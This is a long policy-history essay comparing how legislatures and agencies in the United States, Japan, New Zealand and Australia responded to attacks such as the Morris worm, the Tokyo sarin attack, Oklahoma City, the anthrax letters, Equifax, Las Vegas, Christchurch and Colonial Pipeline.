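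The weakness of a response team is that it can publicise a software flaw but can't make anyone fix it. GAO describes later break-ins in which intruders used a known flaw. In one case the vendor hadn't supplied a repair, and in another the site had received the repair but hadn't installed it. In June 1989, seven months after the worm, GAO was still recommending that the president's science adviser set up a group to make security policy for the whole internet.

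Representative Wally Herger introduced a bill against computer viruses in July 1988, several months before the worm, and tried again in January 1989. Other members proposed similar legislation. None of these bills became law, even though the worm was the kind of event that a policy entrepreneur might hope for.

It is hard to prove why the bill died, but prosecutors turned out not to need it. They already had the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, and 48 states had computer-crime laws. GAO worried that the 1986 act was untested against viruses and left important terms undefined. But a jury convicted Morris under it in January 1990, and he received a fine, probation and 400 hours of community service. An appeals court upheld the conviction the following year, ruling that prosecutors had to prove only that Morris meant to enter computers without permission, not that he meant to cause harm.

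The limited damage probably mattered too. The worm wasted the time of its victims, who were mainly researchers. Like the accident at Three Mile Island, it alarmed people chiefly because of what might have happened. Congress did not amend the 1986 act to deal more directly with harmful programs until 1994.

CERT lasted, and it became a coordination centre for the similar teams it inspired in other countries. The Department of Homeland Security, which set up its own team in 2003, took over much of CERT's role in national defence. The 1986 act is also still in force, with many amendments.

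### Sarin in Matsumoto and Tokyo

Aum Shinrikyo, a religious cult, carried out two sarin attacks in Japan within nine months. On June 27, 1994, its members released the nerve agent in a residential part of Matsumoto, a city in central Japan. They wanted to kill judges who were hearing a land dispute involving the cult. Seven people died within days and hundreds fell ill.

Suspicion fell on Yoshiyuki Kono, a local resident who had called for help and whose wife was in a coma (she died in 2008 without recovering). The police searched his home and took away chemicals, and much of the press treated him as the culprit. Within a week the authorities announced that the poison was sarin, which a householder was very unlikely to have made, but the suspicion lasted for months. Most people thought it was a local crime, or even an accident with garden chemicals, so the Diet, Japan's parliament, had little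 reason to legislate.

Late in 1994 the police also detected traces of sarin by-products near an Aum compound at the foot of Mount Fuji, and the newspaper *Yomiuri Shimbun* reported the discovery on January 1, 1995. No Japanese law at the time specifically prohibited making or possessing sarin, and the government did not close this obvious gap despite the evidence of a continuing danger.

On March 20, 1995, the cult attacked the Tokyo subway during the morning rush hour. More than a dozen people eventually died and thousands needed medical attention. The police raided Aum's premises two days later, and new rules followed quickly:

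- **April 5, 1995:** Japan promulgated a law to carry out the Chemical Weapons Convention, an international treaty.
- **April 21:** It promulgated a law aimed specifically at sarin and similar substances. This banned making, importing, possessing or transferring them, with a maximum penalty of life imprisonment for releasing them.
- **September 15:** It ratified the convention.

Investigators in Chicago failed to identify the Tylenol poisoner, but they understood what had happened well enough to choose a remedy. In Matsumoto, investigators had a suspect, but their focus on him led them to the wrong problem, and a false explanation of this kind can delay a policy more than having no explanation.

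Kono's ordeal can't explain the whole difference. The subway attack injured far more people, and it happened in the capital, on lines that converged on the government district. It was also the second attack, and once people connected it with Matsumoto, they could see that the same group had used a chemical weapon more than once and might do so again. This fits Birkland's point that two events close together reinforce each other, although here people recognized the importance of the earlier event only after the later one.

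The subway attack gave Japan a reason to finish joining the convention quickly, and it could ratify within six months because other people had already written the text. Diplomats in Geneva finished it in 1992 after more than a decade of negotiations, and Japan signed when it opened for signature in January 1993. Members must destroy their chemical weapons, accept inspections, and make it a crime for anyone on their territory to develop or use such weapons. Japan's implementing law was also too long and technical for officials to have produced it in the 16 days after the attack.

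The sarin law was newer than the convention, but it was short, and it was easy to support because almost nobody had a legitimate reason to own sarin and the law exempted permitted research. The convention imposed heavier burdens. It required chemical companies to declare certain activities and admit inspectors, and it required the Japanese government to pay for destroying chemical weapons that its army had abandoned in China during the Second World War.

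Japan banned the poison in a month, but found it much harder to agree on what to do about the cult, which had thousands of members. The government tried to disband Aum under a 1952 law against subversive organisations, which lawyers and civil-liberties groups had distrusted for decades. An independent commission refused in January 1997 because it did not think the weakened cult was likely enough to attack again. The Diet did not pass a law letting the authorities keep such groups under surveillance until December 1999, more than four years after the attack. All of these laws remain in force.

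### The slower American ratification

The United States signed the convention on the same day as Japan, and President Clinton sent it to the Senate in November 1993. The Senate gave its consent on April 24, 1997, more than two years after the subway attack.

After the Tokyo attack, a Senate subcommittee investigated Aum and held hearings in the autumn of 1995, and supporters of the convention cited the attack. But it had happened in another country, and a month after it a bomb destroyed a federal building in Oklahoma City, which shifted Congress's attention to explosives and, soon afterwards, pathogens.

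Ratification also required 67 votes in the Senate. Jesse Helms, who became chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee in 1995, firmly opposed the convention and held it back while he pressed the administration to reorganise its foreign-policy agencies. He and other critics argued that inspectors could not reliably detect cheating, that the most dangerous governments would not join, and that inspections would expose American companies' secrets. The Tokyo attack did not settle this argument. Supporters could argue that the convention would oblige every member to outlaw what Aum had done, while critics could reply that a cult willing to commit murder was unlikely to respect a treaty.

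The large chemical companies supported the convention, for reasons similar to those of the drug manufacturers in 1982. They had helped to shape its inspection rules, and it restricted trade in certain chemicals with countries that did not join. Their trade association estimated that staying out could cost American firms up to $600 million a year in exports.

Even that was not enough in 1996. The Senate scheduled a vote for September, but Bob Dole, the Republican candidate for president, opposed the convention as it stood, and the administration asked for a postponement to avoid losing. The Senate finally had to decide because Hungary became the 65th country to ratify in October 1996, which meant that the convention would take effect on April 29, 1997, with or without the United States. If the Senate missed that date, Americans would have no part in setting up the inspection body. Clinton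 accepted 28 conditions, Dole changed his position, and the Senate approved the convention by 74 votes to 26, five days before the deadline.

No American law applied the convention to companies and individuals until Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998. In 2014 the Supreme Court narrowed the act's reach, ruling that prosecutors could not use it against a woman who had tried to poison her husband's lover, but left the act in force. The convention now has 193 members.

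## 1995 to the present: explosives and pathogens after Oklahoma City and the anthrax letters

On April 19, 1995, a truck bomb outside the federal building in Oklahoma City killed 168 people. Its main explosive was ammonium nitrate, a common fertiliser, which one of the bombers had bought from a farm cooperative in Kansas under a false name. Congress passed a terrorism law almost exactly a year later. Congress didn't pass a law on sales of the fertiliser until 2007, and the government still hasn't put that law into effect.

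Like the Patriot Act, the 1996 terrorism law consisted largely of ready-made measures. Allies of the Clinton administration had introduced a counterterrorism bill in February 1995, two months before the bombing. Republicans added limits on habeas corpus petitions, through which prisoners ask federal courts to review their convictions. They had wanted these limits for years, mainly to speed up executions, and some of the victims' relatives supported the limits after the bombing. The law also banned fundraising for foreign terrorist groups and required manufacturers to put a detectable chemical in plastic explosives, although the bombers were Americans who had used fertiliser.

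### Ammonium nitrate

The 1996 law's only measure on fertiliser was to order a study. One idea was to mix an additive into ammonium nitrate to make it harder to detonate. The National Research Council, which advises the government on science, reported in 1998 that it knew of no practical additive that would do this reliably. The Irish Republican Army had already made bombs from fertiliser diluted with limestone. The remaining option was to control who could buy ammonium nitrate.

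The Fertilizer Institute, the manufacturers' main trade association, opposed compulsory additives because they would raise costs and might not work. It preferred a voluntary campaign that asked dealers to report suspicious customers. By 2007 it supported a federal law to register buyers, which would leave the product unchanged and spare companies a growing variety of state rules. Farm retailers also accepted registration in principle, but they worried about paperwork and delays. Farmers buy fertiliser in a few busy weeks and often send someone else to collect it, so a dealer could lose the sale if a background check was slow.

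So the industry didn't stop Congress from legislating in 2007. But the law left the implementing rule to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which has never finished it. Most of the dates below come from DHS's *Unified Agenda of Federal Regulatory and Deregulatory Actions* (2025).

| Date | Step |
| --- | --- |
| December 2007 | Congress orders DHS to regulate sales and transfers, with a final rule due in a year |
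| October 2008 | DHS asks for comments before drafting a rule |
| August 2011 | DHS publishes a proposed rule |
| December 2011 | The comment period ends |
| June 2019 | DHS publishes laboratory tests and asks for more comments |
| September 2025 | DHS lists the rule as a "long-term action" and the date of the next step as "To Be Determined" |

The last entry was a step backwards, because DHS (2024) had listed the programme at the "proposed rule stage" a year earlier. There is no sign that it has moved since. The 2007 statute remains in the U.S. Code, including a section that requires the department to inspect sellers' records, but no seller has to keep the records it describes.

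The proposed rule would require every buyer and seller of ammonium nitrate to apply for a registration number, according to *Ammonium Nitrate Security Program*, a page by CISA, the DHS agency now responsible for the rule. The government would check each applicant against its terrorist watchlist. Sellers would have to turn away anyone without a number and photo identification, unless a registered buyer had authorised that person to collect the fertiliser. They would also have to keep records for two years and, according to Greenhouse Management's *Proposed Ammonium Nitrate Security Program announced*, report a theft or loss within 24 hours of discovering it.

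The hard part was deciding what counts as ammonium nitrate, because first-aid cold packs and many blended fertilisers contain it. Congress let DHS decide how much a mixture must contain before the rule applies. A low threshold would cover shops that sell cold packs, while a high one would let a bomb-maker buy an exempt mixture. The tests that CISA (2019) published were meant to help set the threshold by examining whether someone could turn commercially available products into weapons.

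That is a real difficulty, but it doesn't explain the years since 2019. A better explanation is that few people had a reason to push for the rule. DHS expected it to cost several hundred million dollars over ten years, mostly to people who had never misused fertiliser. Each year of delay benefited dealers who disliked the law and did little harm to those who supported it. The danger may also have shrunk without a rule, because many dealers had stopped selling ammonium nitrate to avoid the liability, and farmers could often use urea instead.

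In April 2013, ammonium nitrate at a fertiliser depot in West, Texas, caught fire and exploded, killing 15 people. Even this didn't help the case for a register of buyers. Most of the debate that followed was about storage, fire safety and keeping such depots away from homes and schools, none of which required a register.

### The chemical-plant programme

After September 11, many officials feared that terrorists would attack a chemical plant or steal from one. Senator Jon Corzine introduced a bill on plant security in October 2001, and a Senate committee approved it unanimously the following July. The chemical industry then lobbied against the bill, mainly because it could have pushed companies to switch to safer chemicals or processes, and the full Senate never voted on it.

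Congress finally acted in October 2006, with a short section in a spending law. The section required DHS to set security standards for high-risk plants but didn't let it reject a company's plan for lacking any particular security measure. The section was set to expire after three years.

DHS set up the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards (CFATS) in 2007. GAO's *Chemical Security* (September 2026) describes how the programme worked. Companies that held more than a set amount of any of about 300 chemicals had to report it. The government used the reports to pick out the plants where an attack or theft would do most harm, about 3,200 of some 45,000 by 2023. Those plants had to write a security plan that met 18 standards on matters such as fences, computer security and background checks, and inspectors were supposed to visit every two years. The programme covered explosive forms of ammonium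 nitrate inside a plant, but it did not control sales or transfers (Occupational Health & Safety, *DHS Setting Up Ammonium Nitrate Regulatory Program*, 2008).

Implementation was slow here too. DHS didn't begin checking plant workers against the terrorist watchlist until December 2015, and it extended the checks to all covered plants only in July 2019. By then Congress had renewed the programme several times. Homeland Security Today's *Three-Year CFATS Reauthorization Signed Just Before DHS Program Was Set to Expire* reported that President Trump signed the next renewal one day before the deadline.

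Congress let the programme expire on July 28, 2023. The House had voted 409 to 1 to extend it for another two years, as Axios' *So long CFATS for now* (2023) reported. With the Senate about to leave for the summer, Senator Gary Peters asked it to pass the bill by unanimous consent, which saves days of debate but fails if any senator objects. Senator Rand Paul objected, questioning whether the programme worked and whether it duplicated others. Bloomberg Government's *Chemical Industry Warns of Risks as Congress Lets Rule Lapse* describes failed last-minute talks with Paul's office.

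CFATS has not come back. Its roughly 100 inspectors moved to ChemLock, a voluntary advice programme, and supporters tried to revive CFATS through other bills. Garbarino (2024), a House Republican, proposed setting aside $70 million to run it, and 3E, a chemical-compliance company, reported an attempt to attach it to the annual defence bill. In January 2025 the Biden administration withdrew a pending revision of the CFATS rules. Chemical Facility Security News (2025), a specialist blog, had expected to treat a withdrawal as an admission that CFATS was dead, but hesitated because the administration was withdrawing many other rules at the same time.

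GAO found that the number of staff working on chemical security fell from 214 to 52 between September 2024 and September 2025. The administration's 2026 budget proposal, quoted in Chemical Facility Security News' *Reader Comment* (2026), called for cutting $40 million and 178 full-time posts, partly by ending ChemLock. The administration justified the cuts by citing the expiry of CFATS and the government's own delay in finishing the ammonium nitrate rule, which those staff would have enforced. ChemLock has survived, but most of its on-site assessments have ended.

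The companies that CFATS regulated wanted it back after it expired, so indifference does not fully explain its end. The American Chemistry Council, the trade association whose members had helped defeat Corzine's bill, said in *Congress Must Act* that the country had "lost an important tool in the fight against terrorism". Companies had already paid for their fences and cameras, and they valued the watchlist checks, which they cannot do themselves.

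But companies did not need the programme. A lapse lost them no sales and ended some of their paperwork, so they had little reason to make renewal their main demand of Congress. DHS estimates that more than 89 million people live or work within two miles of a plant that uses high-risk chemicals, but most of them have probably never heard of CFATS. Birkland saw a similar weakness in FEMA, which was less able than the FBI or the CIA to rally supporters when Congress was deciding which agencies to put into DHS. A sunset clause makes this kind of weakness especially dangerous, because supporters have to win every renewal. For CFATS, a single objection from Paul was enough to cause a lapse.

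It is hard to tell whether the lapse has made anyone less safe. DHS says it checked about 500,000 people and found 13 on the watchlist. GAO treats those matches as evidence of a real threat, but being on a watchlist does not mean someone was planning an attack. The checks cost the government about $500,000 a year for roughly eight years, or about $300,000 per match, which is cheap if even one of the 13 was dangerous. GAO recommended voluntary checks as a replacement, but DHS refused, citing privacy, legal problems and cost. DHS has not assessed how the lapse affected security at the plants, and its old inspection data are no longer in a form GAO could use. Much of the remaining evidence comes from officials and six companies that GAO interviewed, all of which had taken part in CFATS.

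### Plague bacteria by mail

In May 1995, a few weeks after Oklahoma City, Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with ties to white supremacists, ordered three vials of plague bacteria from a supplier in Maryland. He used the letterhead of a laboratory that did not exist, and the supplier sent the vials. Its staff became suspicious only when Harris telephoned to complain that the delivery was late. The police found the vials unopened in his car. Owning plague bacteria was not a crime, so prosecutors charged Harris with fraud over the false order, and he received probation.

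Nobody was hurt, and the case alone would probably have led only to a few hearings. But Congress was already working on a terrorism bill, and two months earlier Aum Shinrikyo's sarin attack in Tokyo had shown that private groups might use such weapons. The 1996 law therefore required the health department to list dangerous pathogens and toxins ("select agents") and regulate transfers of them. The department's final rule, published in October 1996, six months after the law, required both laboratories in a transfer to register with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and file a form.

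The Oklahoma City bombing led to a working rule on pathogens within 18 months, but none on the fertiliser used in the bomb. The pathogen rule was much easier to write because it affected only a few hundred laboratories, many of which depended on government grants. A fertiliser rule would have affected thousands of dealers and a great many farmers. The American Society for Microbiology, which represents many of the scientists affected by the pathogen rule, also wanted some regulation and helped to shape it.

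The rule, however, covered only laboratories that sent or received select agents, so one that already had anthrax in its freezer could keep it without telling anyone. In 1999 the Justice Department asked Congress to make it a crime to possess such agents without a good reason. Congress held hearings but did not pass the measure.

### The anthrax letters

The first anthrax letters were postmarked September 18, 2001. Doctors confirmed the first case on October 4. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. One letter reached the office of Tom Daschle, the Senate majority leader, and closed a Senate office building for three months. Investigators wanted to know which laboratories held the strain in the letters, but the government had no complete list because of the gap in the 1996 rule.

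Two laws followed:

- **The Patriot Act (October 2001)** made it a crime to possess a biological agent without a peaceful reason. It also barred certain people from having select agents at all, including convicted felons and citizens of countries that the United States accused of supporting terrorism.
- **The Bioterrorism Act (June 2002)** required every laboratory that held select agents to register, whether or not it transferred them. It also required the FBI to screen the people who handled them, and it extended the system to diseases of crops and livestock.

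The effect of the letters is hard to separate from that of September 11 because the letters referred to the attacks and many people assumed the same group was responsible. The Patriot Act would probably have passed without the letters. The Justice Department had wanted the new offence since 1999, and Congress was already working on the larger bill when doctors confirmed the first anthrax case.

The anthrax letters probably mattered more than September 11 for the 2002 law. Chemical plants are a rough comparison, since September 11 made people worry about both chemical and biological attacks, but only a biological one followed. Congress passed the pathogen law in nine months, with one vote against it in the House and none in the Senate, but took five years to pass the law on chemical plants. The comparison is imperfect because chemical companies had far more political influence than microbiologists.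 Still, it is hard to believe Congress would have moved so fast on laboratory registration if nobody had sent anthrax to the Senate.

Congress also benefited from having an existing system to build on. By 2001 the CDC had a list of select agents, an office to handle them and several years of experience with the laboratories. The new offence for barred persons referred to the 1996 list, and the 2002 law extended registration from transfers to possession. The earlier rule, a minor one passed after a case in which nobody was hurt, had already settled the kind of arguments about definitions that later delayed the ammonium nitrate rule for years.

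In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender of the anthrax letters was Bruce Ivins, an Army scientist who worked on anthrax vaccines. Ivins died by suicide before prosecutors could charge him, and a National Research Council review later found that the scientific evidence alone could not prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the sender had authorised access, and registering his laboratory under the extended rule would not have stopped the attack. In 2012 the government added stricter checks on the reliability of staff who work with the most dangerous agents.

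The select agent rules are still in force and have no sunset clause. The government must review the list of agents every two years, which gives officials and scientists a regular chance to correct it. Laboratories must register to work legally with these agents, so the scientists whom the rules burden also depend on the registration system. Some gave up, including Iowa State University, which destroyed its anthrax collection in October 2001 rather than guard it.

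### Money for preparedness

The letters also showed that many health departments were poorly equipped to handle an outbreak. In October 2001 the Bush administration asked for about $1.5 billion in extra money to counter bioterrorism, and Congress provided nearly $3 billion. Part of this went to state and local health departments through a CDC grant programme, and another programme helped hospitals prepare.

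The CDC grants fell from about $940 million in 2002 to roughly $620 million by 2013, then rose to $735 million by 2024. After inflation, the 2024 amount is less than half of the 2002 amount. Funding for the hospital programme fell from $515 million in 2003 to $305 million in 2024, a cut of about two-thirds in real terms.

Congress provided large one-off sums during the 2009 influenza pandemic, the 2014 Ebola epidemic and Covid-19. But a health department can't easily hire permanent laboratory staff with money that will run out in a year or two, and the staff it trains during one emergency may be gone by the next.

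State health officials lobbied for preparedness money every year, and members of Congress like grants that reach their own districts. But that kind of support can also spread money thinly. Birkland describes how some federal grants for emergency equipment after September 11 left smaller cities "flush with preparedness funds" while New York and Washington went short. Preparedness also has to compete for money in every annual budget, and when it works, the public sees very little. A member of Congress who trims a preparedness grant in a quiet year may face no consequences, while a laboratory that ignores the select agent rules can lose its registration.

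## 2017 to 2022: data theft, bump stocks, a live-streamed massacre and ransomware

After an attack, agencies and presidents have often acted on weaker legal authority than the FDA had in the Tylenol case, and their measures have been easier to undo. Four events between 2017 and 2021 are useful to compare because a different mix of regulators, presidents and parliaments responded to each.

### Equifax

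In September 2017 Equifax, one of the three companies that keep credit records on most American adults, disclosed that hackers had stolen personal data. The theft affected about 147 million people and included Social Security numbers and dates of birth, which a thief can use to borrow money in someone else's name. The hackers got in through a flaw in Equifax's web software. A repair had been available for about two months before the theft began, and the DHS response team had warned Equifax about the flaw, but the company failed to fix it. After the Morris worm, GAO had described the same failure to fix known flaws.

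Congress quickly held hearings. Richard Smith, who had just resigned as Equifax's chief executive, testified before several committees in early October. The first hearing took place two days after the Las Vegas shooting and had to compete with it for coverage. Members proposed heavy fines for credit bureaus that lose data, but the law Congress passed in May 2018 instead gave people the right to freeze their credit records for free. A freeze stops most lenders from seeing the record, so a thief can't easily open an account in the victim's name. In many states the bureaus had charged up to about $10 for this. The provision was part of a bill to loosen banking rules, which had powerful supporters of its own.

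But Congress also rejected a new consumer protection. Seven weeks after Equifax disclosed its data breach, the Senate voted 51 to 50 to cancel a federal rule that would have stopped many financial companies from using arbitration clauses to block class-action lawsuits, although opponents of the repeal had cited the breach.

Regulators did more with powers they already had. New York extended its cybersecurity rules for banks to credit bureaus in June 2018. In July 2019 Equifax agreed to pay at least $575 million to settle with two federal agencies and most of the states. People who already had credit monitoring could ask for $125 in cash, but the settlement set aside only $31 million for these payments, enough to pay 248,000 people in full. Far more applied, and the Federal Trade Commission warned them to expect much less.

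Congress had still not passed a general privacy law at the end of 2025. It came closest in 2022, when a House committee approved a bill by 53 votes to 2, but the full House never voted on it. The parties disagreed about whether people should be able to sue companies directly and whether a federal law should override stricter state ones. Like the drug manufacturers in 1982, technology companies would prefer one national law to many local ones. But about twenty states have passed their own privacy laws, and California in particular doesn't want Congress to weaken its law.

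The Equifax breach was a weak argument for a general privacy law, because the company was already subject to federal data-security rules for financial firms. The more obvious remedy was to enforce those rules with larger penalties. The harm people feared was also not apparent. In 2020 the Justice Department charged four members of the Chinese military with the theft, and investigators said they had seen no sign of anyone using the data for fraud.

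### Las Vegas and the ban on bump stocks

On October 1, 2017, a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel fired into the crowd at an outdoor concert, killing 58 people and wounding more than 500. Two of the wounded died later, so some counts give 60 deaths. He had fitted his rifles with bump stocks. A semi-automatic rifle fires one shot each time the shooter pulls the trigger. A bump stock lets the rifle slide back and forth, so the recoil pulls the trigger away from the shooter's finger and pressure from the other hand pushes it back. With a bump stock, a rifle can fire 400 to 800 rounds a minute, compared with about 60 for an ordinary person using the same rifle without one.

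Within days, members of Congress introduced bills to ban bump stocks, but none became law. The National Rifle Association suggested that the Bureau of Alcohol, Tobacco, Firearms and Explosives (ATF) review the devices instead, and House Speaker Paul Ryan preferred a regulatory fix because it would be quicker. It would also spare Republicans a vote on gun control.

ATF took more than a year after the shooting to issue its final rule, in December 2018. The rule classified bump stocks as machine guns, which federal law has restricted since 1934, and gave owners 90 days to destroy them or hand them in. But ATF had previously concluded more than ten times, under several administrations, that rifles with these bump stocks were not machine guns. Senator Dianne Feinstein, who wanted a ban, warned in March 2018 that ATF lacked the authority to impose one and that gun manufacturers would exploit its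 weak reasoning in court.

Michael Cargill handed over two bump stocks under protest and sued. In the US Supreme Court's *Garland v. Cargill* (2024), six justices agreed with him and three dissented. The 1934 law defines a machine gun as a weapon that fires more than one shot "automatically" and "by a single function of the trigger", and the case depended on those two phrases:

- **"A single function of the trigger."** Justice Clarence Thomas, for the majority, read this as the movement of the trigger that releases a shot. With a bump stock, the trigger still has to reset and move again before each shot, so each shot is a separate function. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, dissenting, read the phrase as the shooter's act of starting to fire. On her reading, one pull is enough, because the shooter then only has to keep pressing the rifle forward.
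- **"Automatically."** Thomas held that this forward pressure was an extra manual input, so the rifle did not fire automatically even if one accepted Sotomayor's reading of the first phrase. ATF had replied that someone firing an ordinary machine gun must also keep pressing something, namely the trigger. Thomas answered that holding down the trigger is part of its function, while pushing on the front of the rifle is not.

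ATF also argued that the narrow reading would make the 1934 law easy to evade. The majority replied that the law still covered all traditional machine guns. It added that Congress could have defined machine guns by their rate of fire but instead defined them by how the trigger works.

Justice Samuel Alito joined the majority even though he wrote that the Congress of 1934 would have seen no material difference between a machine gun and a rifle with a bump stock. He thought the shooting strengthened the case for amending the law but could not change its meaning.

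Executive action of this kind is fragile because an attack can change what officials want to do without enlarging their powers under an old statute, and anyone who loses property to the new interpretation can challenge it in court. Opponents could also cite ATF's earlier letters against it. Stretching an old law became even riskier two weeks after *Cargill*, when the Court ruled in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* that judges should no longer defer to an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute.

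Alito also suggested that Congress might already have banned bump stocks if ATF had kept to its original view. That is plausible, since the rule removed the most urgent reason to legislate, but events after the ruling give it only limited support. Four days later, Senator Martin Heinrich asked the Senate to pass a ban by unanimous consent, and one Republican objected (The Washington Times, 2024). A House bill, the *Closing the Bump Stock Loophole Act of 2025* (US Congress, 2025), had not moved beyond introduction by June 2026. But the shooting was almost seven years old when the Court struck down the ban, so nobody can say what Congress would have done in 2018 without ATF's rule. More than a dozen states have their own bans, which the ruling did not affect.

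### Christchurch

On March 15, 2019, a terrorist killed 51 people at two mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand, and streamed part of the attack live on Facebook. Facebook removed 1.5 million copies of the video in the first day. The attack raised two separate policy problems, the weapons and the video.

New Zealand's government dealt with the weapons first. Six days after the attack, Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern announced a ban on most semi-automatic firearms. That day, the government used an existing power to move many of them into a more tightly controlled category, which stopped people from stockpiling them before the ban. Parliament passed the ban on April 10, 26 days after the attack, with one vote against. Like ATF, the government began with an executive measure, but the statute clearly allowed this one, and Parliament replaced it with a new law within weeks.

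Several things made this easier than in the United States. New Zealand's parliament has a single chamber, its courts cannot strike down a statute, and both main parties supported the ban. The idea was also familiar. A 1997 review by Thomas Thorp, a retired judge, had recommended much stricter gun laws, and Peace Movement Aotearoa's *Arms Amendment Bill* (2019) describes 22 years of campaigning for the review's proposals.

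Parliament gave its committee seven days to examine the bill. The committee received 13,062 submissions, about 60 percent in favour and 26 percent opposed, and heard 22 people in person, according to the New Zealand Law Society's *Select committee recommends passage of arms control bill*. It still found a mistake, a clause that would have required a permit to import any part of certain airguns. The ACT party, which cast the only vote against the bill, agreed with the Law Society that such a rushed process was likely to produce bad law. The government replied that the weapons were too dangerous to leave in circulation while a committee deliberated, and promised a second bill with more time for public comment. The committee on that bill heard 318 people. Parliament passed the second bill in June 2020, creating a register of all firearms and new rules for shooting clubs.

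Later reviews found problems that the ban alone could not solve. A royal commission reported in late 2020 that police had not properly vetted the terrorist's application for a gun licence. The government bought back about 56,000 banned firearms, but the Auditor-General could not tell what share of all banned firearms this was, because New Zealand had no register of them. More recently, the New Zealand Ministry of Justice's *Firearms reform* concluded that governments had often changed the gun laws too quickly to review them properly, leaving rules that some owners find hard to follow. This criticism covers forty years of amendments, and the minister in charge, Nicole McKee of ACT, had been a spokesperson for gun owners before entering parliament. Still, it is plausible that legislating in a week leads to complicated rules.

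The ban still survived a serious attempt to loosen it. McKee proposed letting some competitive shooters use semi-automatic weapons again. RNZ's *'So relieved': Gun control advocates on Arms Act rewrite* (2025) reported that her cabinet colleagues refused, and that the police minister, Mark Mitchell, called it a matter of public safety. The Arms Act 2026, which became law in August, replaced the old statute. According to RACS, the college of surgeons for Australia and New Zealand, it keeps the ban and the register. It also moves gun regulation from the police to an independent agency, which began work in September 2026. Parliament had, however, already revised the 2020 rules on shooting clubs in 2025, although they had received far more scrutiny than the ban. So passing the ban quickly did not make it less durable. It probably helped that the ban applied to weapons most owners could do without,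 while the club rules were a regular nuisance to people who had kept their guns.

Australia's parliament responded to the video by passing a law on "abhorrent violent material" on April 4, 20 days after the attack and shortly before an election. Internet companies must report such material to the police if it shows conduct in Australia, and must remove it "expeditiously" from their services. A company that fails to remove it faces a fine of up to 10 percent of its annual turnover, and an individual can go to prison for up to three years.

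The Law Council of Australia's *Livestream laws could have serious unintended consequences, chilling effect on business* (2019) warned parliament not to rush the bill. The council, which represents the country's lawyers, feared companies would delete footage that journalists and whistleblowers use to expose atrocities. Christian Porter, the attorney-general, replied that Facebook had left the video up for more than an hour and that the companies had shown no urgency when ministers met them. Parliament sent the law for review as soon as it took effect, an approach the law firm Gilbert + Tobin compared to the "fail fast" habits of software companies.

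The review was slow. A parliamentary committee opened its inquiry in September 2021. ZDNet's *eSafety thinks online platforms have done well in removing abhorrent violent content* reports that Australia's online safety regulator said large platforms often removed material within hours of a notice, while some small ones took weeks. This shows that the notices worked in clear cases, such as videos of beheadings. It doesn't show how much the heavy penalties contributed, since large platforms had their own reasons to remove such videos, and it can't show how much lawful footage companies deleted as a precaution. The committee reported in December 2021 and recommended a regular forum with industry. The Australian Government (2026) replied in May 2026 that so much time had passed that "a substantive Government response is no longer appropriate".

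The third response was international. On May 15, 2019, Ardern and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, launched the Christchurch Call, a set of voluntary commitments by governments and technology companies to keep terrorist material off the internet. The United States declined to join at first, citing free speech, but joined in 2021. Nobody can enforce the Call, but the companies, which were already sharing digital fingerprints of terrorist videos, also agreed on an emergency procedure. When a gunman streamed a shooting in Buffalo, New York, in May 2022, the streaming service Twitch cut him off within two minutes. But the Call applies only to those who choose to join, and a copy on another site still drew more than three million views.

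### Colonial Pipeline

On May 7, 2021, criminals locked computers belonging to Colonial Pipeline and demanded a ransom. The company, which carries almost half the fuel used on the American east coast, shut its pipeline for five days. Drivers panicked, and petrol stations across the south-east ran dry. Colonial paid about $4.4 million.

The government responded quickly because much of the work was already under way. In December 2020 a security company had revealed that Russian intelligence had entered federal agencies by hiding malicious code in updates to software from SolarWinds, a Texas company. The government learned of this only because the security company, itself a victim, chose to disclose it.

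| Response | Time after the pipeline attack | What already existed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| President Biden's order on cybersecurity | 5 days | A draft that officials had begun after SolarWinds |
| First security directive for pipelines | 20 days | An emergency power from 2001 and voluntary guidelines |
| Second directive | 10 weeks | The same power and guidelines |
| Incident-reporting law | 10 months | A federal commission's proposal from March 2020 and several bills |

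The presidential order shows that a quick response can be a poor match for the event that prompted it. It told federal agencies to secure their own systems and set standards for the software they buy, which made sense after SolarWinds, but it imposed almost nothing on a private pipeline company. It also set up a board to investigate major cyberattacks, much as others investigate air crashes. In January 2025 the Trump administration dismissed all the board's members while they were investigating Chinese break-ins at American telephone companies. The administration didn't need permission from Congress because Congress hadn't created the board.

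The directives did apply to pipelines. They came from the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which has been responsible for pipeline security since 2001 but had relied on voluntary guidelines. The first told operators of the most important pipelines to report cyberattacks within 12 hours. The second required specific protections. After operators complained that it was too rigid for their equipment, TSA rewrote it in 2022 to let them choose how to meet its goals. Each directive lasts only a year, but TSA has repeatedly renewed them, and in November 2024 it proposed a permanent rule.

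A statute let TSA issue emergency directives without first asking for comments. The Environmental Protection Agency had no authority that explicit over water utilities. In March 2023 it tried to add cybersecurity to existing inspections of water systems by reinterpreting its rules, much as ATF had done with machine guns. Three states and two trade associations for water utilities challenged the policy, a court suspended it in July, and the agency withdrew it in October. So an agency can make lasting policy without new legislation, provided an earlier legislature clearly gave it the power.

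For most other industries, the government needed Congress to pass a law. A 2015 law encouraged companies to share information about cyber threats, but JD Supra's *On the Sixth Day of Data* notes that it did not require them to report attacks. The Colonial Pipeline attack helped make compulsory reporting a serious prospect, but negotiators left it out of the annual defence bill in December 2021. Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 then raised fears of attacks on American infrastructure. The Senate passed a reporting bill within a week, and Biden signed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act on March 15. Nextgov's *CISA expects to finalize key cyber reporting rule by September* (2026) traces the law to all three events, which supports O'Donovan's finding that policy windows tend to open as experience accumulates.

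The act requires operators of critical infrastructure to tell CISA about serious attacks within 72 hours and ransom payments within 24. But these duties begin only when CISA finishes the implementing rule, which must define who counts as an operator and which attacks are serious. CISA's 2024 proposal would have covered more than 300,000 organisations at an estimated cost of $2.6 billion over 11 years. Companies asked for a narrower rule that matched their other reporting duties. They were partly right, because a bank or pipeline operator may have to report the same attack to several agencies in different forms.

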